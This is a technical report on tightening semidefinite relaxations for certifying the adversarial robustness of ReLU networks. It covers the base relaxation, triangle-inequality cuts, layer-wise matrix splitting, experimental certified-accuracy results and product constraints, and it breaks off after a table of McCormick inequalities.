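# Product constraints and cutting planes for tightening semidefinite neural network certificates

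## What a semidefinite certificate is and why it is loose

A neural network can label an image correctly but change its answer when someone alters the pixels by amounts too small to notice. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. An attack program can search for them, but a failed search proves little because a stronger attack may still succeed. Neural network verification instead aims to prove that no input in a stated set, such as all images within a small distance of a given one, changes the label.

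Exact verification of networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output max(0, x), is NP-hard in general, and exact methods may need time that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Many verifiers therefore work with a larger, convex set of behaviours that contains all the real ones. If the worst behaviour in this set is safe, the network is safe too, but if it is unsafe the result is inconclusive, because that behaviour may exist only in the approximation.

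Semidefinite programming offers one of the tightest approximations of this kind. A semidefinite program optimises a linear function over positive semidefinite matrices, which are symmetric matrices with no negative eigenvalue. The notation P ⪰ 0 means that P is positive semidefinite. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) gave the version for ReLU networks of any depth that most later work starts from. This report calls it the base relaxation. It often fails to certify inputs that are very probably safe. One remedy is to add redundant constraints, which every true run of the network satisfies. A redundant constraint is called a cut if it removes some of the false behaviours that the relaxation allows.

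Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, note that leading verifiers rarely use semidefinite relaxations, usually because solving them requires so much computation. Those verifiers split the problem into cases and solve a convex relaxation in each, so the quality of the relaxation still matters.

### The verification problem

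A ReLU network takes an input vector x_0 and computes one layer after another:

x_{i+1} = ReLU(W_i x_i + b_i), for i = 0, …, L − 1.

Here x_i is the activation vector of layer i, W_i and b_i are the layer's weights and biases, and ReLU acts on each entry separately. The output W_L x_L + b_L contains one score per class, and the highest score determines the label.

Take a clean image x̄ with a correct label, and let an attacker move each pixel by at most ε. For any wrong label, the safety measure is the correct label's score minus the wrong label's score. This is a linear function cᵀx_L + c_0, where c is the difference between two rows of W_L and c_0 the difference between two biases. Batten, Kouvaros and colleagues, in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Layer-based Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Cuts*, write the question as a minimisation:

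γ = min cᵀx_L + c_0, subject to the layer equations and to every pixel of x_0 lying within ε of x̄.

If γ is positive, no permitted change makes the wrong label score higher than the correct one. With ten classes, each image has nine such problems, and proving robustness requires a positive γ in all nine.

A convex relaxation enlarges the feasible set, so its value γ_SDP is never above γ. The difference γ − γ_SDP is the relaxation gap. A positive γ_SDP is a certificate that the network is safe. If γ > 0 ≥ γ_SDP, the network is safe but the relaxation does not certify it.

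Most relaxations also need lower and upper bounds l_i and u_i on the activations, which interval arithmetic can provide with little computation. It bounds a neuron's input from below by multiplying each positive weight by the lower bound of its activation and each negative weight by the upper bound, then summing the products and adding the bias. If the resulting interval contains both positive and negative values, the neuron is unstable. Otherwise it is stable, meaning it is always active or always inactive over the input set.

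### From ReLU to a lifted matrix

The layer equations make the problem nonconvex, and the first step of Raghunathan and colleagues is to rewrite them. For one neuron with input x and output z, the statement z = max(0, x) holds exactly when

z ≥ 0, z ≥ x, and z(z − x) = 0.

The product forces z to equal either 0 or x, and the two inequalities make it the larger one. The bounds l ≤ x ≤ u can also be written as a quadratic constraint, (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0, or equivalently x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu.

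Every constraint is now linear or quadratic, but the problem is as hard as before. The second step, lifting, stacks all the variables under a leading 1 to form v = (1, x_0, x_1, …, x_L) and defines the lifted matrix P = vvᵀ. Each entry of P is the product of two entries of v. P[xy] stands for xy, and P[x], in the first column, stands for x itself. A quadratic constraint on the variables therefore becomes a linear constraint on the entries of P. In the table, diag takes the diagonal of a matrix and ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry.

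| Property of the network | Constraint on the lifted matrix |
|---|---|
| Outputs are nonnegative | P[x_{i+1}] ≥ 0 |
| Outputs are at least the inputs to the ReLU | P[x_{i+1}] ≥ W_i P[x_i] + b_i |
| Each output is zero or equals its input | diag(P[x_{i+1} x_{i+1}ᵀ] − W_i P[x_i x_{i+1}ᵀ]) = b_i ⊙ P[x_{i+1}] |
| Activations respect their bounds | diag(P[x_i x_iᵀ]) ≤ (l_i + u_i) ⊙ P[x_i] − l_i ⊙ u_i |
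| P is an outer product vvᵀ | P[1] = 1, P ⪰ 0, rank of P equal to 1 |

The reformulation is exact up to this point. Only the rank condition is still nonconvex, and the third step drops this condition. The base relaxation then minimises cᵀP[x_L] + c_0 subject to the other constraints.

The lifted matrix P has one row for each pixel and each neuron, plus one more. For the deepest network that Raghunathan and colleagues tested, with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons, P has 1,135 rows and about 645,000 distinct entries. The linear constraints involve only some of these entries, namely the squares of single activations and the products that link one layer to the next. The other entries are constrained only by the requirement that P be positive semidefinite.

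That single matrix condition is also the method's main advantage, because it constrains the outputs of different neurons jointly. The usual linear programming relaxation bounds each ReLU separately, so once the input is fixed, one neuron's output does not restrict its neighbour's. Raghunathan and colleagues compared the two bounds for a layer of m neurons with d inputs and random weights of +1 or −1, maximising the sum of the outputs. The linear bound grows in proportion to md, while with high probability the semidefinite bound grows no faster than m√d + d√m.

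### Where the gap comes from

Let x now stand for all the network variables in one vector, and X for the block of P that holds their products. By the Schur complement, P ⪰ 0 is equivalent to X − xxᵀ ⪰ 0. A true run satisfies X = xxᵀ, which means X − xxᵀ is both positive semidefinite and negative semidefinite. Ma and Sojoudi (2020) point out in *A Sequential Framework Towards an Exact SDP Verification of Neural Networks* that the relaxation keeps the first condition and drops the second, and that this omission causes the gap.

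A single variable shows why it is dropped. The region X ≥ x², above the parabola, is convex, but the region X ≤ x², below it, is not, so a convex solver cannot handle the second condition. Without that condition, the entry P[x²] can exceed the square of P[x], and only the bound constraints limit how large it gets.

Any positive semidefinite P with P[1] = 1 is the table of averages and average products of some random vector. The base relaxation therefore allows a mixture of several runs, and the constraints must hold only on average over the mixture, not for each run. If the mixture contains only one run, P has rank one and the answer is exact.

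In *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, Zhang (2020) studied a modified attack problem, which is to find the nearest input whose output falls within a ball around a chosen target. He proved that for one hidden layer the semidefinite relaxation is exact under mild conditions and fails mainly at intermediate ball sizes. For several layers it is usually loose. In his experiments on a convolutional network, the solver found a numerically rank-one solution every time over a single layer, at least for part of the range of ball sizes, but never over two or more layers.

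Zhang's smallest example shows that an extra layer can loosen the relaxation even when it doesn't change the function. Applying ReLU twice gives the same result as applying it once, so ReLU(ReLU(x)) and ReLU(x) pose the same attack problem. But after the lift, the second layer replaces a convex ball constraint on the intermediate vector with a nonconvex hyperboloid, and the true solution is then generally no longer optimal for the relaxed problem.

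### One neuron with no bound on its output

The looseness is easy to compute for one neuron with input x between l and u and output z. Because P is positive semidefinite, its entries are inner products of three vectors: a unit vector e, and vectors for x and z whose components along e are the values P[x] and P[z]. The constraint P[z²] = P[xz] makes the z vector perpendicular to the difference between the z and x vectors. The tip of the z vector therefore lies on a sphere that has the x vector as its diameter. Zhang calls the permitted part of the sphere, with its interior, a spherical cap. Its highest point along e gives

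z ≤ (x + √P[x²]) / 2.

When the network runs on an actual input, √P[x²] equals |x|, so the right-hand side is exactly max(0, x). In the relaxation, P[x²] can be as large as (l + u)x − lu, and the limit on z increases as P[x²] does.

If the input x lies in [−4, 1], then P[x²] ≤ 4 − 3x. At x = 0 this permits P[x²] = 4, so z can reach (0 + 2)/2 = 1, although the true output is 0. The corresponding lifted matrix, with rows (1, 0, 1), (0, 4, 2) and (1, 2, 2), satisfies every constraint and has rank 2.

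This false point is an equal mixture of two ReLU runs, one with x = 2 and z = 2, the other with x = −2 and z = 0. Their averages are x = 0 and z = 1, and the average of x² is 4. The first run violates the bounds [−4, 1] on x, but the relaxation applies the bound constraint only to the average of (x + 4)(x − 1). This product is 6 for the first run and −6 for the second, so its average is zero and the constraint is satisfied.

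With the input in [−4, 0], the neuron is always inactive and its output is exactly 0, but the base relaxation is still loose. It permits P[x²] = −4x, so at x = −1 the output can reach (−1 + 2)/2 = 0.5. Averaging the same two runs gives this value, now with weight 1/4 on x = 2 and 3/4 on x = −2. Batten and colleagues plot both intervals and observe that for a single neuron the base relaxation is inexact unless l = u, whereas the linear relaxation is exact for every stable neuron. The difference arises because the base relaxation lacks the triangle inequality, which is the upper edge of the smallest convex region around the ReLU's graph.

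Bounding z would tighten the relaxation in both cases. For the first neuron, the bounds 0 ≤ z ≤ 1 add the constraint P[z²] ≤ P[z], which lowers the limit at x = 0 from 1 to 0.8. For the inactive neuron, setting both bounds on z to zero forces P[z²] = 0 and removes the error. The base relaxation imposes such bounds on the input and on every hidden layer except the last, so neurons in the last hidden layer lack them, as in the example.

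On real networks, the certificate depends heavily on the intermediate bounds. When Raghunathan and colleagues left them out, more than 90% of the test images went uncertified. In experiments on deeper networks, however, Ueda and colleagues found that the same bounds bring no benefit and make the semidefinite program harder to solve reliably. Part of the disagreement arises because the first result concerns tightness and the second concerns numerical behaviour.

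How much of a neuron's slack reaches the final answer depends on the objective. For the input range [−4, 1], the relaxation permits z up to 25/24, while the true maximum is 1. If the objective rewards only large z, the gap is about 0.04, even though the error at x = 0 is 1. If it also penalises large x, more of the slack reaches the answer. In practice, the single-neuron weakness can outweigh the benefit of reasoning about neurons jointly. On a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, Batten and colleagues found that the base relaxation verified fewer images than plain linear programming at ε = 0.03, 0.035 and 0.04, and took longer.

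### Certificates as weighted sums of constraints

Every semidefinite relaxation has a dual problem, and the dual gives a more direct account of what a certificate is. To prove that a function f is at least γ_SDP on a set that quadratic constraints describe, give each constraint a multiplier and look for an identity of the form

f − γ_SDP = (sum of multiplier × constraint) + (a quadratic that is never negative).

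We write each inequality as g ≥ 0 and each equality as h = 0. Multipliers must be nonnegative for inequalities but can have either sign for equalities. On an actual run of the network, the right-hand side cannot be negative, so f ≥ γ_SDP. A quadratic function is nonnegative everywhere exactly when its coefficient matrix is positive semidefinite, so finding the multipliers reduces to solving one matrix inequality.

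This is the S-procedure, which Pólik and Terlaky (2007) trace to control theory in *A Survey of the S-Lemma*. If there is only one quadratic constraint and some point satisfies it strictly, then a suitable multiplier exists for every true claim. Derinkuyu and Pınar credit the first proof of this to Yakubovich in 1971. With several quadratic constraints, only an approximate version of the result holds. A network has at least one such constraint for every neuron, so a true claim about it may have no certificate of this form.

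Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, base their verifier on this view. One matrix collects the constraints on the input set, another collects those on the ReLUs, and a third encodes the safety property. If some admissible choice of multipliers makes the sum of the three negative semidefinite (the same condition with signs reversed), the network is safe. Knowing more about a neuron allows more choices for its multipliers. For instance, if a neuron is always active, z ≥ x holds with equality, so the multiplier on that constraint may take either sign.

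The bound can be written in terms of either the lifted matrix or the multipliers. The two forms give the same value under a mild technical condition, which *A Geometric View of SDP Exactness in QCQPs and its Applications* (2020) describes as strict feasibility of the dual. The multiplier form for general quadratic problems goes back to work by Shor and others in the 1980s, according to *General Heuristics for Nonconvex Quadratically Constrained Quadratic Programming* (2017).

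The inactive neuron with input in [−4, 0] provides a complete example. The best certificate for an upper bound on z is the identity

1/2 − z = (1/8)(x + 4)(0 − x) − (1/2) z(z − x) + (1/8)(2z − x − 2)²,

which the reader can check by expanding, and which holds for every x and z. The first term is nonnegative within the bounds, the second is zero for any ReLU, and the third is a square. The identity proves z ≤ 1/2. No other choice of multipliers can prove less than 1/2, because the relaxation contains a point where z equals 1/2.

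The constraint z ≤ 0 is redundant, since the bounds on x already imply it for the true neuron. But adding it introduces a new multiplier, and setting that multiplier to 1 and all the others to 0 proves z ≤ 0. Adding a redundant constraint cannot weaken the bound, because setting its multiplier to zero recovers the old certificate. It strengthens the bound only if the old constraints could not already produce the same inequality as a weighted sum plus a nonnegative quadratic. Otherwise, it only makes the problem larger.

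Optimisation researchers have long known that redundant constraints can tighten a dual bound. *A survey of hidden convex optimization* (2019) gives an example in which the variable is a square matrix X that satisfies XᵀX = I. This equation is equivalent to XXᵀ = I because X is square, yet the dual bound can fall short of the true optimum when only one of them is imposed and is exact when both are. *A Lagrangian relaxation view of linear and semidefinite hierarchies* (2012) gives a general explanation. Problems that differ only in redundant constraints are equivalent, but their multiplier relaxations are not. For the polynomial problems it treats, adding enough redundant constraints brings the bound as close to the true value as desired.

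Most of the practical difficulty is in finding enough useful redundant constraints. *Toward Globally Optimal State Estimation Using Automatically Tightened Semidefinite Relaxations* (2023) explains, for problems in robotics, that a useful redundant constraint restores some of the structure the lifted matrix lost when the rank condition was dropped. The paper calls the search for the right form and number of these constraints tedious, and replaces it with a numerical procedure. Candidates are easier to list for neural networks, because bounds and ReLU inequalities are available for every neuron, but it is harder to decide which ones are worth the extra computation.

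### Two yardsticks for a cut

A more direct measure of a cut is the share of the relaxation gap that it closes. Computing this share requires the true worst-case value γ, which only an exact method can provide. Fazlyab and colleagues compared relaxations with exact mixed-integer programming on random networks with ten inputs, averaging over 100 networks at each depth. The task was to bound a maximum, so looser methods return larger numbers. With one hidden layer, the true average was 1.07 and the base relaxation gave 1.13. With two layers, the true average was 2.04 and the base relaxation gave 2.74, about a third too high. Their relaxation, which adds constraints that couple pairs of neurons, reduced this to 2.52. They report no exact values for three or more layers, so at those depths one can compare relaxations with each other but cannot measure the remaining gap.

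For larger networks, researchers usually count test images. Certified accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly and the method proves robust. Attack accuracy is the share that the network still classifies correctly after a projected gradient descent (PGD) attack, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels in the direction that pushes the network's output furthest from the correct label. A sound method cannot certify an image that the attack causes the network to misclassify, so certified accuracy cannot exceed attack accuracy.

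Raghunathan and colleagues evaluated three handwritten-digit networks in this way on 1,000 test images, with ε = 0.1. They reported errors, which are shown in the table as accuracies.

| Training method | Attack accuracy | Certified, base relaxation | Certified, linear programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on a gradient bound | 85% | 80% | 3% |
| Training against a linear relaxation | 82% | 80% | 78% |
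| Training against PGD attacks | 91% | 82% | 0% |

On the third network, 9% of the images are neither broken by the attack nor certified by the relaxation. A perfect relaxation would not necessarily certify them all, because a stronger attack might succeed on some. Raghunathan and colleagues found evidence for this in the margin, which is how far the correct label's score exceeds the next highest after the attack. The margin averaged 4.5 on certified images and 1.2 on uncertified ones, many of which were close to being misclassified. The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack therefore reflects both looseness in the relaxation and weakness in the attack.

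The gap between attack accuracy and certified accuracy also depends on the sample of test images. Batten and colleagues later ran PGD on the same three networks with the first 100 test images and obtained attack accuracies of 84%, 80% and 94%. They list these beside the earlier certified figures for the base relaxation. Both figures are 80% for the second network, so the relaxation appears to leave no gap, but the original measurements, which used the same images for both figures, show a gap of two percentage points.

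The gap and certified accuracy can disagree because certified accuracy depends only on the sign of the bound. Suppose the true worst-case value for an image is 0.3 and the relaxation returns −0.5. A cut that raises the bound to −0.1 closes half the gap but leaves the image uncertified. On another image, a cut may raise the bound from −0.01 to 0.01 and certify the image while closing hardly any of the gap. Each image also needs a positive bound against every wrong label, so large improvements on eight labels do not certify it if the bound for the ninth stays negative. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by ten makes the gap ten times larger but leaves both accuracies unchanged, so raw gaps from different networks are not comparable.

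## First steps: the triangle inequality and smaller matrices

In the one-neuron example, the base relaxation allowed outputs that were too large. Linear programming verifiers already use a straight line as an upper bound on each output, and Batten and colleagues added the same bound to the semidefinite program. They also showed that several smaller matrices can replace the single lifted matrix without changing the answer. The layer relaxation combines these two steps.

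### The upper edge of a ReLU

Suppose that a neuron's input x lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u. ReLU is a convex function, so between any two points its graph lies on or below the straight line that joins them. The line through the endpoints (l, 0) and (u, u) gives a valid upper limit on the output:

z ≤ u(x − l) / (u − l).

This triangle inequality, together with z ≥ 0 and z ≥ x, defines the smallest convex region that contains the graph. Batten and colleagues take the inequality from a 2017 paper by Ehlers. The same construction applies to stable neurons, with slope k = (ReLU(u) − ReLU(l)) / (u − l) and upper bound z ≤ k(x − l) + ReLU(l). The bound becomes z ≤ x for an always-active neuron, where k = 1, so z = x, and z ≤ 0 for an always-inactive one, where k = 0, so z = 0.

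In a network, the input to a neuron in layer i + 1 is an entry of W_i x_i + b_i. If l̂_{i+1} and û_{i+1} are the bounds on these inputs and k_i holds the slopes, the inequality in entries of the lifted matrix is

P[x_{i+1}] ≤ k_i ⊙ (W_i P[x_i] + b_i − l̂_{i+1}) + ReLU(l̂_{i+1}).

The cut involves only entries from the first column of P. It therefore adds one linear inequality per neuron and no new variables, which makes it the least computationally demanding tightening available.

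For the neuron with input in [−4, 1], the line gives the constraint z ≤ (x + 4)/5. At x = 0, this lowers the limit on z from 1 to 0.8, while the true output is 0. The constraint removes the earlier false point, which mixes in a run with x = 2, above the upper bound of 1. A mixture of runs whose inputs are all within the bounds never lies above the line, so the cut removes only mixtures that contain an out-of-range run.

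Brown, Schmerling and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming*, plot several such cases. In some, the line cuts into the region the semidefinite constraints allow, and in others it misses that region and adds nothing. They also observe that the cut enforces the bounds on the neuron's input. This follows because z ≥ 0 is compatible with the line only if x ≥ l, and z ≥ x only if x ≤ u.

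The squared output bound z² ≤ uz gave the same limit of 0.8 at x = 0. The agreement is no accident. The squared bounds on input and output together imply the whole triangle inequality here, through the identity

(x + 4)/5 − z = (1/25)(x + 4)(1 − x) + (3/5) z(1 − z) − (2/5) z(z − x) + (1/25)(x + 4 − 5z)².

The first two terms are nonnegative within the bounds, the third is zero for any ReLU, and the fourth is a square. A similar identity exists whenever −l ≥ u, that is, when the range extends at least as far below zero as above it.

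When u is larger than −l, the identity would need a negative multiplier on the output bound, which certificates don't allow. For an input in [−1, 4], the base relaxation again allows z = 1 at x = 0, with P[z²] = 2. The squared output bound has no effect because it only requires P[z²] ≤ 4, while the triangle inequality lowers the limit on z to 0.8. The triangle inequality is also tighter for always-active neurons. With the input in [0, 1], the base relaxation allows z ≈ 0.60 at x = 0.5 even with the squared output bound, while the triangle inequality forces the correct value of 0.5.

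With the cut, the bound is also at least as good as the linear programming bound, because the first column of any feasible P satisfies every constraint of the linear program. The base relaxation alone lacks this guarantee.

### Removing inactive neurons

The cut also allows a smaller matrix. If a neuron is always inactive, the triangle inequality and P[z] ≥ 0 force P[z] = 0. Where the relaxation also bounds the square of z, the diagonal entry P[z²] must be zero too. A positive semidefinite matrix with a zero on its diagonal has zeros throughout that row and column. In the last hidden layer, which may lack the squared bound, the objective uses only P[z], so setting the rest of the row to zero does not affect the optimum. In both cases, the solver can delete the row and column.

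The matrix shrinks from 1 + Σ n_i rows to 1 + Σ n̂_i rows, where n̂_i is the number of neurons in layer i that are not always inactive. It shrinks more for small perturbations, which leave more neurons stable. Batten and colleagues point out that one could also delete the inactive neurons from the network before applying the base relaxation. That would use the triangle inequality implicitly, but it was not part of the original work on the base relaxation.

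Ueda and colleagues describe this removal as a popular preprocessing step and apply it in all their experiments. They caution that it cannot find every inactive neuron. Fast bound calculations overestimate the range of a neuron's input, so some neurons that never activate still look unstable. Finding them all would require exact verification, which is almost as hard as the original problem.

An always-active neuron equals a linear function of the previous layer, so one could substitute it out too. Splitting the matrix makes this more complicated.

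### One matrix for each pair of layers

The linear constraints on the lifted matrix P involve only products within one layer or between adjacent layers. A product such as P[x_0 x_2ᵀ] appears in neither these constraints nor the objective, and matters only because P must be positive semidefinite. The solver therefore does not need the values of such entries, as long as some choice of values would make P positive semidefinite.

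Zheng, Fantuzzi and Papachristodoulou (2021), in *Chordal and factor-width decompositions for scalable semidefinite and polynomial optimization*, explain when such a completion exists. Their condition uses a graph with one node per layer and an edge between two layers if the problem uses their products. The graph is chordal if every cycle of four or more nodes has an edge joining two nodes that are not neighbours in the cycle. For a chordal graph, a positive semidefinite completion exists exactly when the block for each maximal clique is positive semidefinite. A maximal clique is a group of mutually connected nodes that cannot be enlarged. The layers of a network form a chain, which is chordal because it has no cycles, and its maximal cliques are the pairs of adjacent layers.

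A small example from Zheng and colleagues has three variables in a chain and one unknown product, between the first and the third:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 1 | ? |
| 2nd | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3rd | ? | 1 | 2 |

Filling the missing entries with zeros gives a matrix that is not positive semidefinite. But the upper-left and lower-right 2×2 blocks both are, so by the theorem some value makes the whole matrix positive semidefinite. The value 2 works and gives a matrix of rank one.

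For a network, Batten and colleagues define one matrix P_i for each pair of adjacent layers, built from the vector (1, x_i, x_{i+1}). Each P_i must be positive semidefinite and satisfy the ReLU, bound and triangle constraints for its two layers. Layer i + 1 appears in both P_i and P_{i+1}, so the two matrices must agree on their shared block:

P_i[x̄_{i+1} x̄_{i+1}ᵀ] = P_{i+1}[x̄_{i+1} x̄_{i+1}ᵀ], where x̄_{i+1} = (1, x_{i+1}).

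With these agreement constraints, the split problem has the same optimal value as the single-matrix problem with the triangle inequality. In *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations*, Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio add that without the triangle inequality, the split problem is equivalent to the base relaxation. The split therefore affects only the computation, and any gain in tightness comes from the triangle inequality.

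The agreement constraints add computation, since a shared layer of 100 neurons needs 5,150 equations, one for each distinct entry of the shared block except the fixed corner. Merging several layers into one matrix removes some of these equations but makes the matrix larger. Batten and colleagues used a routine from the software package SparseCoLO to balance the number of equations against the matrix size.

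They also tested a version that takes less computation and requires only the first columns to match, P_i[x_{i+1}] = P_{i+1}[x_{i+1}]. This needs 100 equations instead of 5,150. Adjacent matrices must assign the same average to each activation but may differ in their squares and products. The resulting bound is still valid and at least as good as the linear programming bound, though it can be looser than the one from the full layer relaxation.

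The multiplier form of the problem splits similarly. A certificate requires a large matrix of weighted constraints to be positive semidefinite, and this matrix has zeros wherever the problem uses no product. Zheng and colleagues show that, for chordal patterns, such a matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when it is a sum of smaller positive semidefinite pieces, one per clique. Xue, Lindemann and Alur (2022) used this result in *Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification* to break the large matrix inequality in the verifier of Fazlyab and colleagues into an equivalent collection of smaller ones. They then split the collection again for a further speedup, and tested both versions on networks that had learned the dynamics of a cart balancing a pole.

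Any cut that uses products between non-adjacent layers would break the split into small matrices. A constraint on P[x_0 x_2ᵀ] connects layers 0 and 2, so layers 0, 1 and 2 must share one matrix. A constraint on P[x_0 x_3ᵀ] closes the chain into a cycle of four layers with no shortcut, and the theorem no longer applies until one adds more products. Linear cuts preserve the split even when they join non-adjacent layers, because they use only first-column entries, and each layer's first-column entries appear in one of the small matrices.

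This also makes it hard to substitute out always-active neurons. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour et al., 2026) replaces each such neuron with its linear expression in earlier layers. The ReLU equation of a later neuron then contains products with activations two or more layers back, which the small matrices do not include. To keep the matrices small, the method replaces each missing product with linear upper and lower bounds, so an exact equation becomes a set of looser inequalities. Substitution cut the solving time of the layer relaxation by more than 40% when active neurons outnumbered unstable ones by more than two to one. The bound also loosened less when more neurons were stable.

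### Accuracy and time in the experiments

Batten and colleagues tested eight fully connected networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. For each network, they took the first 100 test images and discarded those it misclassified.

The smallest network, 64×2, has two hidden layers of 64 neurons and was not adversarially trained. It is the network on which the base relaxation did worse than linear programming at three radii. Batten and colleagues varied ε from 0.01 to 0.05, and the layer relaxation had higher verified accuracy than both linear programming and the base relaxation across the range. It was also about a hundred times faster than the base relaxation.

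The other seven networks appear below, with the solver's time per image in brackets. Raghunathan and colleagues had tested the base relaxation on three networks, MLP-Adv, MLP-LP and MLP-SDP. These were trained with PGD attacks, a linear relaxation and a penalty on a gradient bound, respectively.

| Network | ε | Attack accuracy | Layer relaxation | First-column agreement only | Base relaxation | Linear programming |
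|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-Adv | 0.1 | 94% | 91% (160 s) | 72% (81 s) | 82% (3,974 s) | 65% |
| MLP-LP | 0.1 | 80% | 80% (12 s) | same | 80% (2,453 s) | 79% |
| MLP-SDP | 0.1 | 84% | 84% (3,392 s) | same | 80% (17,726 s) | 35% |
| 6×100 | 0.026 | 91% | 75% (545 s) | 24% (31 s) | not given (2,456 s) | 21% |
| 9×100 | 0.026 | 86% | 35% (470 s) | 18% (39 s) | not given (2,386 s) | 18% |
| 6×200 | 0.015 | 96% | 92% (2,133 s) | 33% (89 s) | not given (16,030 s) | 30% |
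| 9×200 | 0.015 | 91% | 42% (1,874 s) | 27% (131 s) | not given (19,698 s) | 27% |

The layer relaxation was faster than the base relaxation on every network, by factors from about 4.5 on 6×100 to about 200 on MLP-LP. The times for the base relaxation are averages over only three images.

The split cannot explain all of the speedups, because MLP-LP and MLP-SDP have a single hidden layer and so only one pair of layers. Their speedups must come from removing inactive neurons and from the way the software prepares the problem for the solver. Raghunathan and colleagues found that, for a typical input, 20% of the hidden neurons in MLP-LP switch between active and inactive, compared with 75% in MLP-SDP. MLP-LP therefore has more stable neurons, which fits its much larger speedup.

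Even with several layers, the split keeps the whole input layer in one matrix. Lan and colleagues use 6×100 to mean five hidden layers of 100 neurons. Before any neurons are removed, the split replaces this network's single matrix of 1,285 rows with one of 885 rows and four of 201. For the 64×2 network, the largest matrix shrinks only from 913 rows to 849, which hardly accounts for a hundredfold speedup.

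The speedup appears to depend heavily on how the problem is prepared. Lan and colleagues solved the layer relaxation directly, without SparseCoLO or the custom conversion code that Batten and colleagues had written. It took 2,164 seconds per image on MLP-Adv and 1,900 on 6×100, compared with 12,079 and 6,760 for the base relaxation on the same machine. The layer relaxation was still faster, but by factors of about 5.6 and 3.6.

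The 82% and 91% accuracy figures on MLP-Adv need more care because they come from different experiments. Raghunathan and colleagues measured 82% on 1,000 random test images, with bounds from interval arithmetic. Batten and colleagues measured 91% on 100 images with symbolic interval propagation, which gives narrower bounds because it tracks how neurons depend on shared inputs. Bounds alone can have a large effect, as linear programming certified none of the images on this network in the first experiment and 65% in the second.

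Lan and colleagues list certified accuracy for the layer relaxation with both kinds of bounds, and credit the results to Batten and colleagues:

| Network | Interval arithmetic | Symbolic propagation |
|---|---|---|
| MLP-Adv | 80% | 91% |
| MLP-LP | 80% | 80% |
| MLP-SDP | 80% | 84% |
| 6×100 | 60% | 75% |
| 9×100 | 22% | 35% |

With interval arithmetic, the layer relaxation certifies 80% on each of the first three networks, while the base relaxation certified 82%, 80% and 80%. The layer relaxation cannot be looser when the bounds are the same, so the two-point drop on MLP-Adv must come from the different images or numerical error in the solver. So on these three networks, the improvement over the base relaxation probably comes mostly from narrower bounds.

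The one-neuron identity may explain this. The squared bounds limit each activation's root-mean-square distance from the middle of its range. The root mean square of a sum is at most the sum of the root mean squares, so a neuron's input already satisfies the squared bound for the range that interval arithmetic computes. The identity then applies to every unstable neuron with −l̂ ≥ û and a squared output bound, so the triangle inequality adds nothing for those neurons. When symbolic propagation finds a narrower range, the squared bound on the input is no longer guaranteed, and the triangle inequality can add new information to the relaxation.

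On the deeper networks, the layer relaxation improves on linear programming from 21% to 75% on 6×100 and from 30% to 92% on 6×200. It is unknown how much of this gain comes from the triangle inequality, because neither Batten and colleagues nor Lan and colleagues give an accuracy for the base relaxation on any of the four networks. Boyer and colleagues retrained 9×100 and 9×200 in 2026 and reran the comparison, but for the base relaxation they report only times, 6,717 and 48,817 seconds per image, against 559 and 906 for the layer relaxation. The base relaxation was so slow that they ran it on just 30 images. The layer relaxation certified 41 of 96 correctly classified images on 9×100 and 56 of 100 on 9×200.

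The version that needs less computation includes the triangle inequality for every neuron and a positive semidefinite matrix for every pair of layers, but on 6×100 it certifies only 24%, three percentage points more than linear programming. On both nine-layer networks it certifies no more than linear programming does. This is some indirect evidence that most of the gain on deep networks depends on passing information about squares and products from one layer to the next, which the agreement constraints do.

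A cleaner test of the triangle inequality exists only for very small networks. Brown and colleagues generated 100 random networks with two inputs and one hidden layer of ten neurons, and computed the true minimum for each with mixed-integer programming. With only one hidden layer, the matrix cannot be split into smaller ones, so splitting does not affect the comparison. The relaxation with the triangle inequality was exact on some of these networks, while the base relaxation was never exact.

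Depth remains a serious problem for the layer relaxation. From the 6×100 network to the 9×100 network, at the same radius, accuracy under attack falls by 5 points and certified accuracy falls by 40. On 9×100, 51 of the 100 test images survive the attack but have no certificate.

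## Multiplying bounds together, and which products are already implied

The triangle inequality limits only the first column of the lifted matrix, but on deep networks most of the layer relaxation's gain seemed to come from squares and products. Product constraints limit those entries directly. One paper proves that these constraints only add computing time, while another reports large gains from them.

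### Building a product constraint

If two quantities a and b are nonnegative on every run of the network, so is their product ab. When a and b are linear in the activations, ab is quadratic, and lifting turns ab ≥ 0 into a linear inequality on the entries of P. Sherali and Adams present this as a general method, usually called RLT, in *A Reformulation-Linearization Technique for Solving Discrete and Continuous Nonconvex Problems* (1998). The reformulation step multiplies valid inequalities, and the linearization step replaces each product of variables with a new variable. In a semidefinite relaxation, these new variables are already entries of P, so a product constraint adds an inequality but no variables.

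The simplest factors are bounds. Suppose that x lies between l_x and u_x, and y between l_y and u_y. Then x − l_x, u_x − x, y − l_y and u_y − y are all nonnegative. Multiplying each factor in x by each factor in y gives four inequalities, which Anstreicher (2007), in *Semidefinite Programming versus the Reformulation-Linearization Technique for Nonconvex Quadratically Constrained Quadratic Programming*, writes out in this form:

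| Factors | Constraint on P[xy] |
|---|---|
| (x − l_x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0 | P[xy] ≥ l_x P[y] + l_y P[x] − l_x l_y |
| (u_x − x)(u_y − y) ≥ 0 | P[xy] ≥ u_x P[y] + u_y P[x] − u_x u_y |
| (x − l_x)(u_y − y) ≥ 0 | P[xy] ≤ l_x P[y] + u_y P[x] − l_x u_y |
| (u_x − x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0 | P[xy] ≤ u_x P[y] + l_y P[x] − u_x l_y |

They are also known as the McCormick inequalities.

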